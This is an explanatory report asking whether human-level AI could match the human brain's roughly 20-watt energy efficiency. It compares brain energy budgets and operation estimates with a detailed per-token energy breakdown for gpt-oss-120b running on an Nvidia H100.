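# Can human-level AI be as energy-efficient as the human brain?

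## What would it mean for AI to be as energy-efficient as a brain?

A computing system's energy efficiency is the amount of useful work it does per unit of energy. The usual comparison for AI is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. The largest AI models run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised computers and draw megawatts (millions of watts). *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) compares the two figures and infers a gap "of many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, an article for general readers, Riaz (2026) similarly writes that a brain can follow a printed article on 20 watts, while AI may need "vast computing infrastructure" to reproduce a small fraction of what brains do.

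The two figures describe different amounts of work, because a data centre serves many people at once and a brain serves only one. A megawatt is enough to power 50,000 brains, so the fair comparison is with the work of 50,000 people. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, collects three estimates of the energy behind an ordinary chatbot answer, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google and the research group Epoch AI, which range from 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours. At a third of a watt-hour each, one megawatt can power about 830 answers every second. To keep up, 50,000 people would each have to write an answer every minute without a break. This rough estimate assumes that all the power goes into answering and that the answers are short. Even so, on this estimate the brain is not many orders of magnitude more efficient at this kind of work.

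Speed also affects the comparison, because a machine that draws more power than a brain may use less energy on a task if it finishes sooner. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has given the same tasks to skilled people and to AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

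The comparison in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* has a further mismatch, because it sets the megawatts that companies use to create a model against the 20 watts used by a brain that already works.

### Power, energy and the work of a language model

Power is the rate of using energy. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute and about 1.7 million in a day. Electricity bills and many estimates of AI's energy use are given in watt-hours instead. A watt-hour is the energy used by running at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. The energy a job takes depends on both power and time, so a 1,000-watt machine that finishes in one second uses less energy (1,000 joules) than a 20-watt machine that takes two minutes (2,400 joules).

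Most of the AI systems in this comparison are large language models, programs that read and write text. A model's weights, also called parameters, store what it has learned. They are usually billions of numbers, and the computer uses them to work out every answer. Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a computer running an ordinary model does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, so a model with 10 billion weights needs about 20 billion operations for each token. Dividing the energy a system uses by the number of tokens it writes gives joules per token. This figure means little unless we know whether it covers the chip alone or also the rest of the computer and the cooling.

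Training sets the model's weights. The computer works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. The energy for each should be counted separately, because training happens once and its energy is spread across all later use. If a training run takes a billion watt-hours and the model then gives ten billion answers, training adds a tenth of a watt-hour to each.

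*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) points out that people learn while they work, so the brain has no separate training phase. It estimates that training a model of 10 billion weights takes as much energy as a whole human body uses in 25 years at about 100 watts, or some 22 million watt-hours. A model of that size is small by current standards, so people have the advantage in learning. Unlike an educated adult's brain, however, a trained model can be copied to any number of machines using almost no energy.

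Designers can reduce the work needed for each token in several ways. A mixture of experts is a model divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token. Its active parameters are the weights it uses for one token, out of all those it stores. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits (binary digits), for instance 4 instead of 16, so the computer moves less data and does simpler arithmetic.

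### Three yardsticks

People who compare brains with machines use at least three measures of efficiency, often without saying which. One is the energy used per operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, which engineers usually quote as its inverse, operations per joule. Another is the power one system draws while running. A third is the total energy a system uses to finish a task, from the start to an acceptable result.

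These can give different results for the same two machines. For example, two hypothetical machines might write market reports of equal quality, where one is a server that many customers share and the other is a small box on somebody's desk.

| | Shared server | Desk box |
|---|---|---|
| Power while running | 1,000 watts | 20 watts |
| Operations per joule | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Reports finished per hour | 100 | 1 |
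| Energy per report | 36,000 joules | 72,000 joules |

The box draws one-fiftieth as much power as the server and performs four times as many operations per joule. But it uses twice as much energy per report, because its program takes eight times as many operations to write one.

Now suppose the same server has only one customer left. It produces just two reports an hour but still draws 800 watts, because much of the work of running a model is the same however few people use it. Each report now takes 1.44 million joules, 20 times as much as on the box.

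Comparisons between real brains and machines also depend on what is measured. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain gets roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computing from a joule as current digital hardware. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws hundreds. But Olin-Ammentorp objects that comparing watts "neglects the relative throughput of these systems", and compares energy per word instead. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses about 6 joules a word. Twelve language models in a public benchmark used less than that, on Nvidia chips serving many requests together. The estimate assumes the models need two tokens per word, which is somewhat high and so overstates their energy use.

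Of the three measures, energy per operation needs the most care when applied to a brain. A signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is not a multiplication, and Olin-Ammentorp concedes that treating it as one is "undoubtedly reductive". That review counts the brain's operations differently from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, finds a much smaller gap, and concludes that a few chips already match its lower estimate for the brain. The machine's efficiency also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* shows efficiency rising two to four times at each step down from 64-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, so an engineer can improve the score considerably just by using less precise numbers. Operations per joule does not measure whether the answers stay as good.

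Energy per finished task comes closest to what most people want to know. Its largest difficulty is the choice of task. The energy of a response is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and both vary from task to task. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared kinds of work across many models on Nvidia's B200 chip, with each model in its most energy-efficient set-up. Problem solving, in which the models write out long reasoning, took an average of 4,625 joules per response, 25 times as much as ordinary conversation. The responses had about ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy because long texts fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at a time. The ratio of AI's energy use to a person's may therefore be very different for mathematics than for conversation.

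Token counts also can't replace energy measurements. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used three hardware platforms to test models with public weights. Excluding extremes at both ends, tokens per attempt varied by a factor of 6 to 14 and energy per token varied independently by a factor of 3 to 10. Ranking the models by tokens identified a substantially different set as efficient than ranking them by joules.

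The energy used per completed task should also include failed attempts. If a system succeeds half the time and its user retries after each failure, each success takes two attempts on average, plus the energy needed to check the results. This calculation applies only when retrying might help. METR describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that was given tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks it always failed, the energy per completed task is undefined, because repeated attempts produced no successes.

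### What counts as human-level

If the measure is the finished task, human-level AI should be defined by results too. Here, the term means AI that does the mental work of a competent person across most kinds of task, whether or not anything inside it resembles a brain. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a similar standard for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI whose mental range and skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult. The paper checks this with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, including tests of reading, writing and mental speed.

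The range of work humans can do is the natural standard for comparing an AI's energy use with a human brain's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may well be a better goal for AI research, but the energy comparison does not depend on human thinking being general.

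Current models cover much of that range, but unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On largely software-related tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, where the answers can be checked.

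AI is further behind on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, but its staff judged none of the designs good enough, Faisal reports. Models are improving at this kind of work too: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

This report is about how much energy a system that meets the full definition would use, not whether anyone can build one. But we can measure joules per task only for tasks that a system completes. We can therefore learn a good deal from today's measurements about the energy used for code and conversation, but almost nothing about how much energy the judgement that models still lack would require.

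### Shared and stand-alone machines

The invented server used 40 times as much energy per report with one customer as with a full load. Real systems also use less energy per request when they are busy, because a chip that handles many requests together (batching) can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. Adolf points out that a model running on one's own desk therefore usually takes more energy per token than one in a data centre. So the question of whether AI can match the brain needs separate answers for a model handling one request at a time and a model handling many together.

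For a model shared by many users in a data centre, efficiency should be measured by the energy used per finished task, including each task's share of the energy used for cooling and during hours when the machines are half idle. The building's total power matters to the local grid but is a poor measure of efficiency.

The other is a stand-alone machine that serves one person or controls one robot, so the energy used to fetch the weights can't be shared among many users. The brain works this way too, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that it is efficient without batching and still responds quickly. A stand-alone machine with a brain's power budget has to stay within 20 watts and work as fast as a brain. Over a four-hour afternoon, a brain uses about 80 watt-hours. A 20-watt machine that took a month to do the same work would stay within the power limit but use 180 times as much energy.

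## How much energy does the human brain use, and how much computing does it do?

The usual estimate of 20 watts for the brain comes from the whole body's power. A typical adult runs on about 100 watts, and the brain uses a fifth of that, according to Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, a collection of published estimates. A diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day would instead give 116 watts for the body and 23 for the brain. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the brain's fuel use, also gives the brain a fifth of the resting body's energy but puts its power at about 17 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 watts. These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is very little compared with the other uncertainties in this subject.

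Some estimates of the brain's power use are lower because they count only the energy delivered by ATP, the molecule that powers nearly everything brain cells do. Cells make ATP by burning glucose, and much of the glucose's energy escapes as heat. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates the power delivered by ATP at 9.6 watts for the whole brain and 4.4 watts for the cortex, the folded outer layer. The figure for glucose energy is fairer for comparisons with machines, since a computer's electricity use also includes what its power supply wastes.

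Thinking hard barely changes the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that tracked the brain's glucose uptake with a radioactive tracer and its blood flow with magnetic resonance imaging. Demanding, goal-directed tasks raised energy use by only about 5%, or roughly one watt. Four hours of concentrated work therefore add about 4 watt-hours to the 80 the brain would have used anyway.

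The brain's background power should count towards the energy a task uses, just as a data centre's idle hours count towards its energy use. The background activity includes storing memories and keeping nerve cells ready to fire, and Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task. Counting only the extra watt that a task adds would make the brain look 20 times as efficient as counting its full 20 watts. One could also argue for counting the whole body's 100 watts, because the brain needs a heart and lungs much as a chip needs cooling. That would make the brain look a fifth as efficient as the 20-watt figure does. But for a machine meant to replace only the brain, 20 watts seems the natural figure to use.

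### How the brain spends its energy

Neuroscientists agree much more on how much energy the brain uses in total than on how that energy is divided. In the brain's grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of the energy to signalling and the rest to upkeep. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated from measured glucose use and the estimated energy use of each process in a human nerve cell (neuron) that only 13% of the cortex's energy goes to spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. By the same calculation, almost three times as much goes to maintaining the resting voltage that cells need whether or not they fire.

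William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the brain's energy use differently, into computation and communication. Their first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), defines a neuron's computation as using signals from many other neurons to estimate or predict something, then encoding the result in the time between its own spikes. Incoming signals let charged atoms (ions) flow into the cell, and the cell uses ATP to pump them back out. Levy and Calvert count the energy used for this pumping as the energy for computation. The energy for communication goes to maintaining the voltage of the axon (the long fibre that carries spikes away), sending the spikes, and recycling the chemical packets that pass signals across synapses.

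They then added up the ATP for each process across the cortex. In the version published in *PNAS* in 2021, computation uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. *Brain power*, a commentary on the paper reposted on Vocal, adds that they assigned another 27% of the cortex's power to growing and building synapses, which suggests that a good part of the brain's energy supports learning. If these three uses account for all of the cortex's power, it uses about 4.9 watts of ATP, reasonably close to the separate estimate of 4.4.

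Levy and Calvert also compared the information a neuron produces per joule with the physical maximum, and found that neurons fall short by a factor of about a hundred million. Other researchers place the brain's computing much nearer the physical limit.

The ratio of 35 between communication and computation depends heavily on how computation is defined. The commentary calls computation "a more subtle concept" than communication, and notes that Levy and Calvert count as communication the processes that earlier studies had found to use the most energy. An AI engineer might define computation differently. The basic computation in a language model is multiplying an incoming number by a weight, and the closest equivalent in a brain is a signal crossing a synapse. Jamadar and colleagues put synaptic transmission at 49% of grey matter's energy. Counting most of that as computation would give a far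 larger share than Levy and Calvert's few per cent. Levy and Calvert's own estimates also changed between versions. In 2020 they had 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20.

Either way, a machine that works like a brain would also have to use energy on communication, so its designers can't treat the 0.1 watts as the power needed for human thought.

### How many operations would match a brain?

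To compare the brain's computing with a chip's, we need an estimate in the chip's units, arithmetic operations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. It estimates how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith considers four methods for making this estimate.

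The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to imitate the brain's parts, such as its synapses and neurons, in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computing needed for that job to the whole brain. The limit method divides the brain's power by the least energy that erasing one bit must release as heat (the Landauer limit), which gives a ceiling of around 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second. The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information moves within the brain, but Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

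Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks 10¹⁵, a million billion, is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain can do, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

A synapse count shows roughly where such numbers come from. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which assumes 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive about one signal per second. That makes 10¹⁵ signals per second, and if a computer can imitate each with a single operation, it needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same assumptions also account for the brain's power:

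- 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules each use 10 watts.
- 10¹¹ neurons firing once per second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike use another 10 watts.

The energy figures come from counting ATP molecules, so it is encouraging that they add up to 20 watts, the brain's power use. But the exact match is partly luck, because Meier rounded every figure to a power of ten.

Each of the three inputs is uncertain. Lennie's figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, at 17,500 per neuron. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses at least 30,000 for the main type of neuron in the cortex's upper layers. Estimates of the firing rate differ more. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average of 4 spikes per second, whereas Lennie calculates that the cortex has enough energy for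 only 0.16. Lennie's argument is hard to dismiss, because even with assumptions chosen to keep the energy per spike low, an average of 3.1 spikes per second across the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain uses. Researchers who record from single cells also find those that fire often more easily, which probably inflates the averages they report. With Lennie's numbers, the cortex handles about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic signals per second, a twentieth of Meier's figure.

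The least certain input is the number of operations needed for each signal. One may be enough if a synapse does little more than add a weighted input. It might take a hundred if the exact timing of signals matters, or if the branches of the receiving cell do their own calculations. With 10¹⁴ synapses, a signal every ten seconds and one operation per signal, the total is 10¹³ operations per second. With 10¹⁵ synapses, a signal every second and a hundred operations per signal, it is 10¹⁷. These totals match the two ends of Carlsmith's range.

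Carlsmith's estimates concern how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's. Carlsmith is not a neuroscientist, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers. The estimates also leave out memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the computer could not hold the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so the program had to recompute the brain's wiring at every step.

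### Operations per joule

Dividing 10¹⁵ operations per second by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Because the brain's power use is known to within a factor of two, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of operations. The table repeats the division for other estimates. Its last column compares the results with a chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule, roughly the peak efficiency of current AI chips.

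| Operations per second needed to match a brain | Brain's operations per joule | Brain compared with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10¹¹ | half as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 5 × 10¹³ | 50 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 times as efficient |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% chance that more is needed) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 50 million times as efficient |

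Every row uses the same chip. Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the brain could be anywhere from slightly less energy-efficient than the chip to thousands of times more efficient, and nobody has an experiment that would determine where in that range it falls.

Some researchers argue for much higher numbers. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, Ma and Guo of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics modelled groups of neurons as storing and processing information in shared electrical rhythms. They estimate that the whole brain could perform 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ per joule, which is 300,000 times the chip's figure. This is a theoretical maximum from simulations, and much of that activity might contribute nothing to a person's performance.

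The brain's score in operations per joule depends on computer software, because the number of operations is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same work. If programmers found a way to match human performance with a tenth of the arithmetic, the brain's score would fall by a factor of ten, even though the brain hadn't changed. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* suggests that rating nervous systems in these units may be a "mismeasurement". The score is useful for showing how wide the range of possible efficiency gaps between brains and chips is, but it can't support a precise claim such as "the brain is 50 times more efficient than a chip".

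### How the brain saves energy

Whatever the right number of operations, the brain does a great deal on 20 watts, and biologists understand some of the reasons.

The brain saves energy partly by sending signals slowly. Quanta Magazine explains that a neuron could in theory fire up to 500 times a second, and would pass on the most information at about 250. But the rate that carries the most information per unit of energy is below 10, and real neurons fire in that range. Synapses also save energy by releasing their chemical signal only about 20% of the time when a spike arrives. The brain makes up for its slow parts by having billions of them working at once, whereas a digital chip has far fewer arithmetic units and runs each of them around a billion times a second.

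Few of those neurons are strongly active at any moment. Lennie subtracted the ATP used for upkeep and resting voltages from the cortex's total supply, which leaves enough for the 0.16 spikes per second mentioned above. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. Raising the average firing rate tenfold would more than double the cortex's energy use. Lennie suggests that this energy limit is one reason we have to pay attention to some things and ignore others. An ordinary language model, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token.

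The brain also keeps its memory where it computes. A synapse's strength determines how much an incoming signal affects the next neuron, so the synapse both stores the equivalent of a weight and applies it. Conventional chips have to fetch weights from memory before using them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times as much energy.

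Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex uses most of its energy to send the results of its computations from one place to another. The brain limits this energy use by keeping most connections short. Jamadar and colleagues describe a network in which neighbouring regions are densely connected and a few hubs carry the long-distance signals, which take more energy to send.

These savings partly depend on one another. For example, sparse firing would save much less if the brain had to fetch every silent synapse's strength from a distant memory before it could tell whether that strength was needed. An engineer who copies only one of these features would therefore probably get only part of the benefit.

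### Ten bits per second

All of these estimates concern activity inside the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) instead measures how much information a person's behaviour conveys, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The main example is typing. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typing random characters is much slower, so finger speed is not the only limit.

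Mental tasks with little or no movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record-holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. The world record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Rates are higher for some everyday activities, at 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so "about 10" is a round figure for a range of roughly 5 to 50. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, which is 100 million times more, and Zheng and Meister regard this difference as largely unexplained.

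At 20 watts and 10 bits of behaviour per second, the brain uses two joules per bit. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it does 10¹⁴ operations per bit. The bit rate reflects how many possibilities a person chose between, not how hard the choice was, so these figures don't show that a machine could produce the same behaviour with far less computing. A doctor who decides whether a patient needs surgery conveys at most one bit, even if the decision took a week of study.

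Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their figure, including the suggestion that people absorb far more than they are aware of. They respond to that one by citing experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The experience rewired the kittens' visual systems, but narrowing the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40 means learning only about two bits.

This reply addresses what brains learn unconsciously, but is less convincing about what they do unconsciously. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver chooses only a few moves each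 second, and the 10 bits measure those choices. For each turn, the solver must also position the fingers, adjust the grip and correct for what the fingertips feel, but none of that counts unless it changes which move the solver makes.

A system that writes reports can do without most of the brain's machinery for moving a body, but a robot's computer would also have to handle balance and grip within the brain's 20 watts.

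## Where does the energy go when a chip runs a language model?

Unlike a brain, an AI chip keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch the ones it needs for every token. When the chip serves only one person, arithmetic uses very little of the energy. Fetching the weights uses more than ten times as much energy as arithmetic, and keeping the rest of the chip running while they arrive uses even more.

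### How a model writes one token

gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because its weights and design are public. It is a mixture of experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 117 billion weights, which take up 65 gigabytes and just fit on one Nvidia H100. The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations at once. The chip itself can hold only tens of megabytes of data, so the weights are stored beside it in stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

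To write a token, the GPU goes through these steps:

1. It turns the previous token into a list of 2,880 numbers.
2. It fetches the first layer's attention weights, which it uses to work out how the earlier text bears on the next token.
3. It reads the KV cache (short for "key-value"), which holds results it has already computed for each earlier token, and adds an entry for the newest one.
4. It picks 4 of the layer's 128 experts, fetches their weights, and multiplies and adds.
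5. It repeats this for the other 35 layers, then fetches a last set of weights to score all 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and picks one.

The GPU then starts again with the new token. By now it has overwritten most of the weights it fetched, because they don't all fit on the chip, so it has to fetch the weights for every layer again. The KV cache saves it from also reprocessing the whole text.

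### The cost of moving data

The table compares the energy needed to multiply a 16-bit number with the energy needed to fetch it, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The older figures come from widely quoted estimates that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014. The recent figure for arithmetic comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), and the one for on-chip memory comes from *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, a 2023 talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally. The figure for HBM comes from *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), which proposes a new chip and also includes measurements of the H100.

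| For one 16-bit number | 2014 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it | 1.1 pJ | 0.15 pJ |
| Read it from a small memory on the chip | 2.5 pJ | 0.8 pJ |
| Read it from memory outside the chip | 325–650 pJ | 55 pJ |

Arithmetic and outside memory both use much less energy than in 2014, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. In 2014, fetching a number from outside memory took 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying it, and it now takes about 370 times as much. Most of the savings in memory came from switching to a different kind. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists an ordinary DDR5 memory module at 12 watts for 51 gigabytes per second. That is 470 picojoules per 16-bit number, no better than in 2014.

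The ratio of transport energy to arithmetic energy is larger for less precise numbers, because reducing precision cuts arithmetic energy by a larger factor. Dally describes a test chip that uses about 0.01 picojoules for each 4-bit operation, while fetching 4 bits from HBM takes about 14 picojoules. This fits a rule of thumb in the notes to Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an interview with Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean, that moving data takes 1,000 times as much energy as a multiplication.

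Most of this energy goes on moving data from one place to another. By Dally's figures, sending a bit one millimetre across a chip takes about 100 times as much energy as adding it. Adiletta and colleagues cite earlier work which found that HBM uses 74% of its energy to move data within the memory stack and only 12% to open the row of cells that holds the data. The bits then travel across the GPU. Dally estimates that a round trip over a large GPU takes 4.8 picojoules per bit, more than the 3.4 picojoules HBM needs to deliver it.

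### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

When a language model reads a prompt, the GPU can process all the tokens together and use each weight it fetches for many of them. The speed of this stage, called prefill, usually depends on how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. The model then writes its response in a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to go through all the layers to produce a single token. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the GPU can fetch data from memory.

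Adiletta and colleagues measured four H100 GPUs running a model with 70 billion weights on 32 requests at once. The GPUs drew 90% of their rated power while reading the prompts but only 34% while writing the responses. During writing, they also used only 32% of their memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data.

Chip design has made this mismatch worse. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

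### A formula for energy per token

Chip designers usually estimate the energy per token by adding the energy for memory access to the energy for computation, according to *Any-Rate* (2026). *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) counts reads of the KV cache separately from reads of the weights. With batching and idle power included, the formula for writing an answer is:

**Energy per token = (weight bytes × energy per byte) ÷ batch size + operations × energy per operation + KV cache bytes × energy per byte + (idle power × time per step) ÷ batch size**

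In one step, the GPU generates one token for each request in the batch. "Weight bytes" are all the bytes of weights it fetches during that step.

Suppose gpt-oss-120b is in the middle of a conversation 2,000 tokens long and has no other users. The inputs are then:

- **Weights:** 5.0 gigabytes. The four experts in each layer add up to 3.6 billion weights at 4.25 bits each, or 1.9 gigabytes. The other 1.5 billion active weights take another 3.1 gigabytes, because the size of the model file implies that OpenAI left them at 16 bits. If all the active weights took 4.25 bits, the total would be 2.7 gigabytes.
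- **Energy per byte:** 28 picojoules, the HBM figure from the table.
- **Arithmetic:** 10.3 billion operations, two for each active weight. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 picojoule per operation on a busy H100, which is more than the 0.15 in the table because it covers the whole chip.
- **KV cache:** 0.08 gigabytes. Each layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes each. Half the layers look back over the whole text, and the other half only over the last 128 tokens.

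Fetching the weights therefore takes 0.14 joules per token, arithmetic takes 0.01 joules, and the KV cache takes 0.002 joules. The total, excluding idle power, is about 0.15 joules, and fetching the weights accounts for more than 90% of it.

The formula leaves out the energy used to read the prompt. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that a longer answer spreads such fixed energy use over more tokens, so joules per token can fall even as the request's total energy rises.

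### Why mixture of experts makes batching less effective

Different tokens need different experts, which limits how much energy batching saves. If 100 requests all used the same 5 gigabytes of weights, batching would cut the energy per request for fetching them by a factor of 100. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates the share of experts that a batch needs as 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ, where *b* is the batch size and *s* is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For gpt-oss-120b, *s* is 32, so by this estimate one request needs 3% of the experts, ten need 27% and a hundred need 96%.

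With 100 requests, the GPU therefore fetches about 61 gigabytes per step, or 0.6 gigabytes per token. Batching cuts the energy for fetching weights by a factor of eight, to 0.017 joules per token. Much of that saving comes from the attention weights, because every request uses them. Ten requests share almost no experts, so the GPU fetches nearly nine times as many as it would for one.

The formula assumes that each token's experts are independent of the others', which is only roughly true. *XShare* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with batches of 32 and 64 needing 62% and 95% of all experts. According to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), the time an expert layer takes at moderate batch sizes also grows in proportion to the number of different experts it has to fetch.

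Mixture of experts still saves energy in large batches by reducing arithmetic. For a batch of 100 requests, a model that used all 117 billion weights for every token would fetch about as much data per step as gpt-oss-120b, but would do 23 times as many operations.

Larger batches would spread the energy of fetching the experts' weights over more requests, but they need room for more KV caches. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the energy needed to read it. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, an H100 has room for nearly 190 caches beside the weights. At gpt-oss-120b's maximum of 131,072 tokens, a single cache takes 4.8 gigabytes, so at most three would fit. Reading one cache of that size takes almost as much energy per token as fetching the weights for a single request.

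*Where Do the Joules Go?* reports that long reasoning texts cut the largest possible batch for Qwen 3 32B from 512 requests to 128. Even at the same batch size, they took 1.5 times as much energy per token as conversation. Adding a second GPU can save energy by making room for more requests. In one of the study's tests of gpt-oss-120b, two GPUs could handle 2,048 requests at a time, compared with 64 on one GPU, and used less energy per token.

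### Why a chip with one user wastes so much energy

The estimate of 0.15 joules for a single request is far too low for a real GPU, because it leaves out the energy the chip uses while it waits. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single request on four kinds of Nvidia GPU. In the main test, the L4, a small GPU with slow memory, used 81% of its memory bandwidth. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but used 27% of it, so it was only about four times as fast.

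Part of the delay comes from outside the GPU. Writing a token involves many small calculations, and an ordinary processor has to start each one. Chen measured the effect using a feature that lets the GPU run the whole sequence on one command, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to these start-up delays, but they can explain only part of it, since the H100 still used just a third of its available bandwidth with the feature on. Adiletta and colleagues suggest other causes, including times when the GPU is waiting for memory and has no other useful calculations it can do.

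If an H100 used 27% of its bandwidth to run gpt-oss-120b, each token would take 5.6 milliseconds. At 34% of its rated 700 watts, the share Adiletta and colleagues measured during writing, the chip would draw about 240 watts, or 1.3 joules per token. Fetching, arithmetic and the KV cache account for only 0.15 joules of that, or about 27 watts. The table counts the other 210 watts as idle power, which includes current leaking through transistors, clock signals, carrying data across the chip, and circuits that are on but unused.

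| Joules per token, gpt-oss-120b on one H100 | 1 request | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching weights | 0.14 | 0.017 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Idle power | 1.2 | 0.04–0.16 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **0.07–0.19** |

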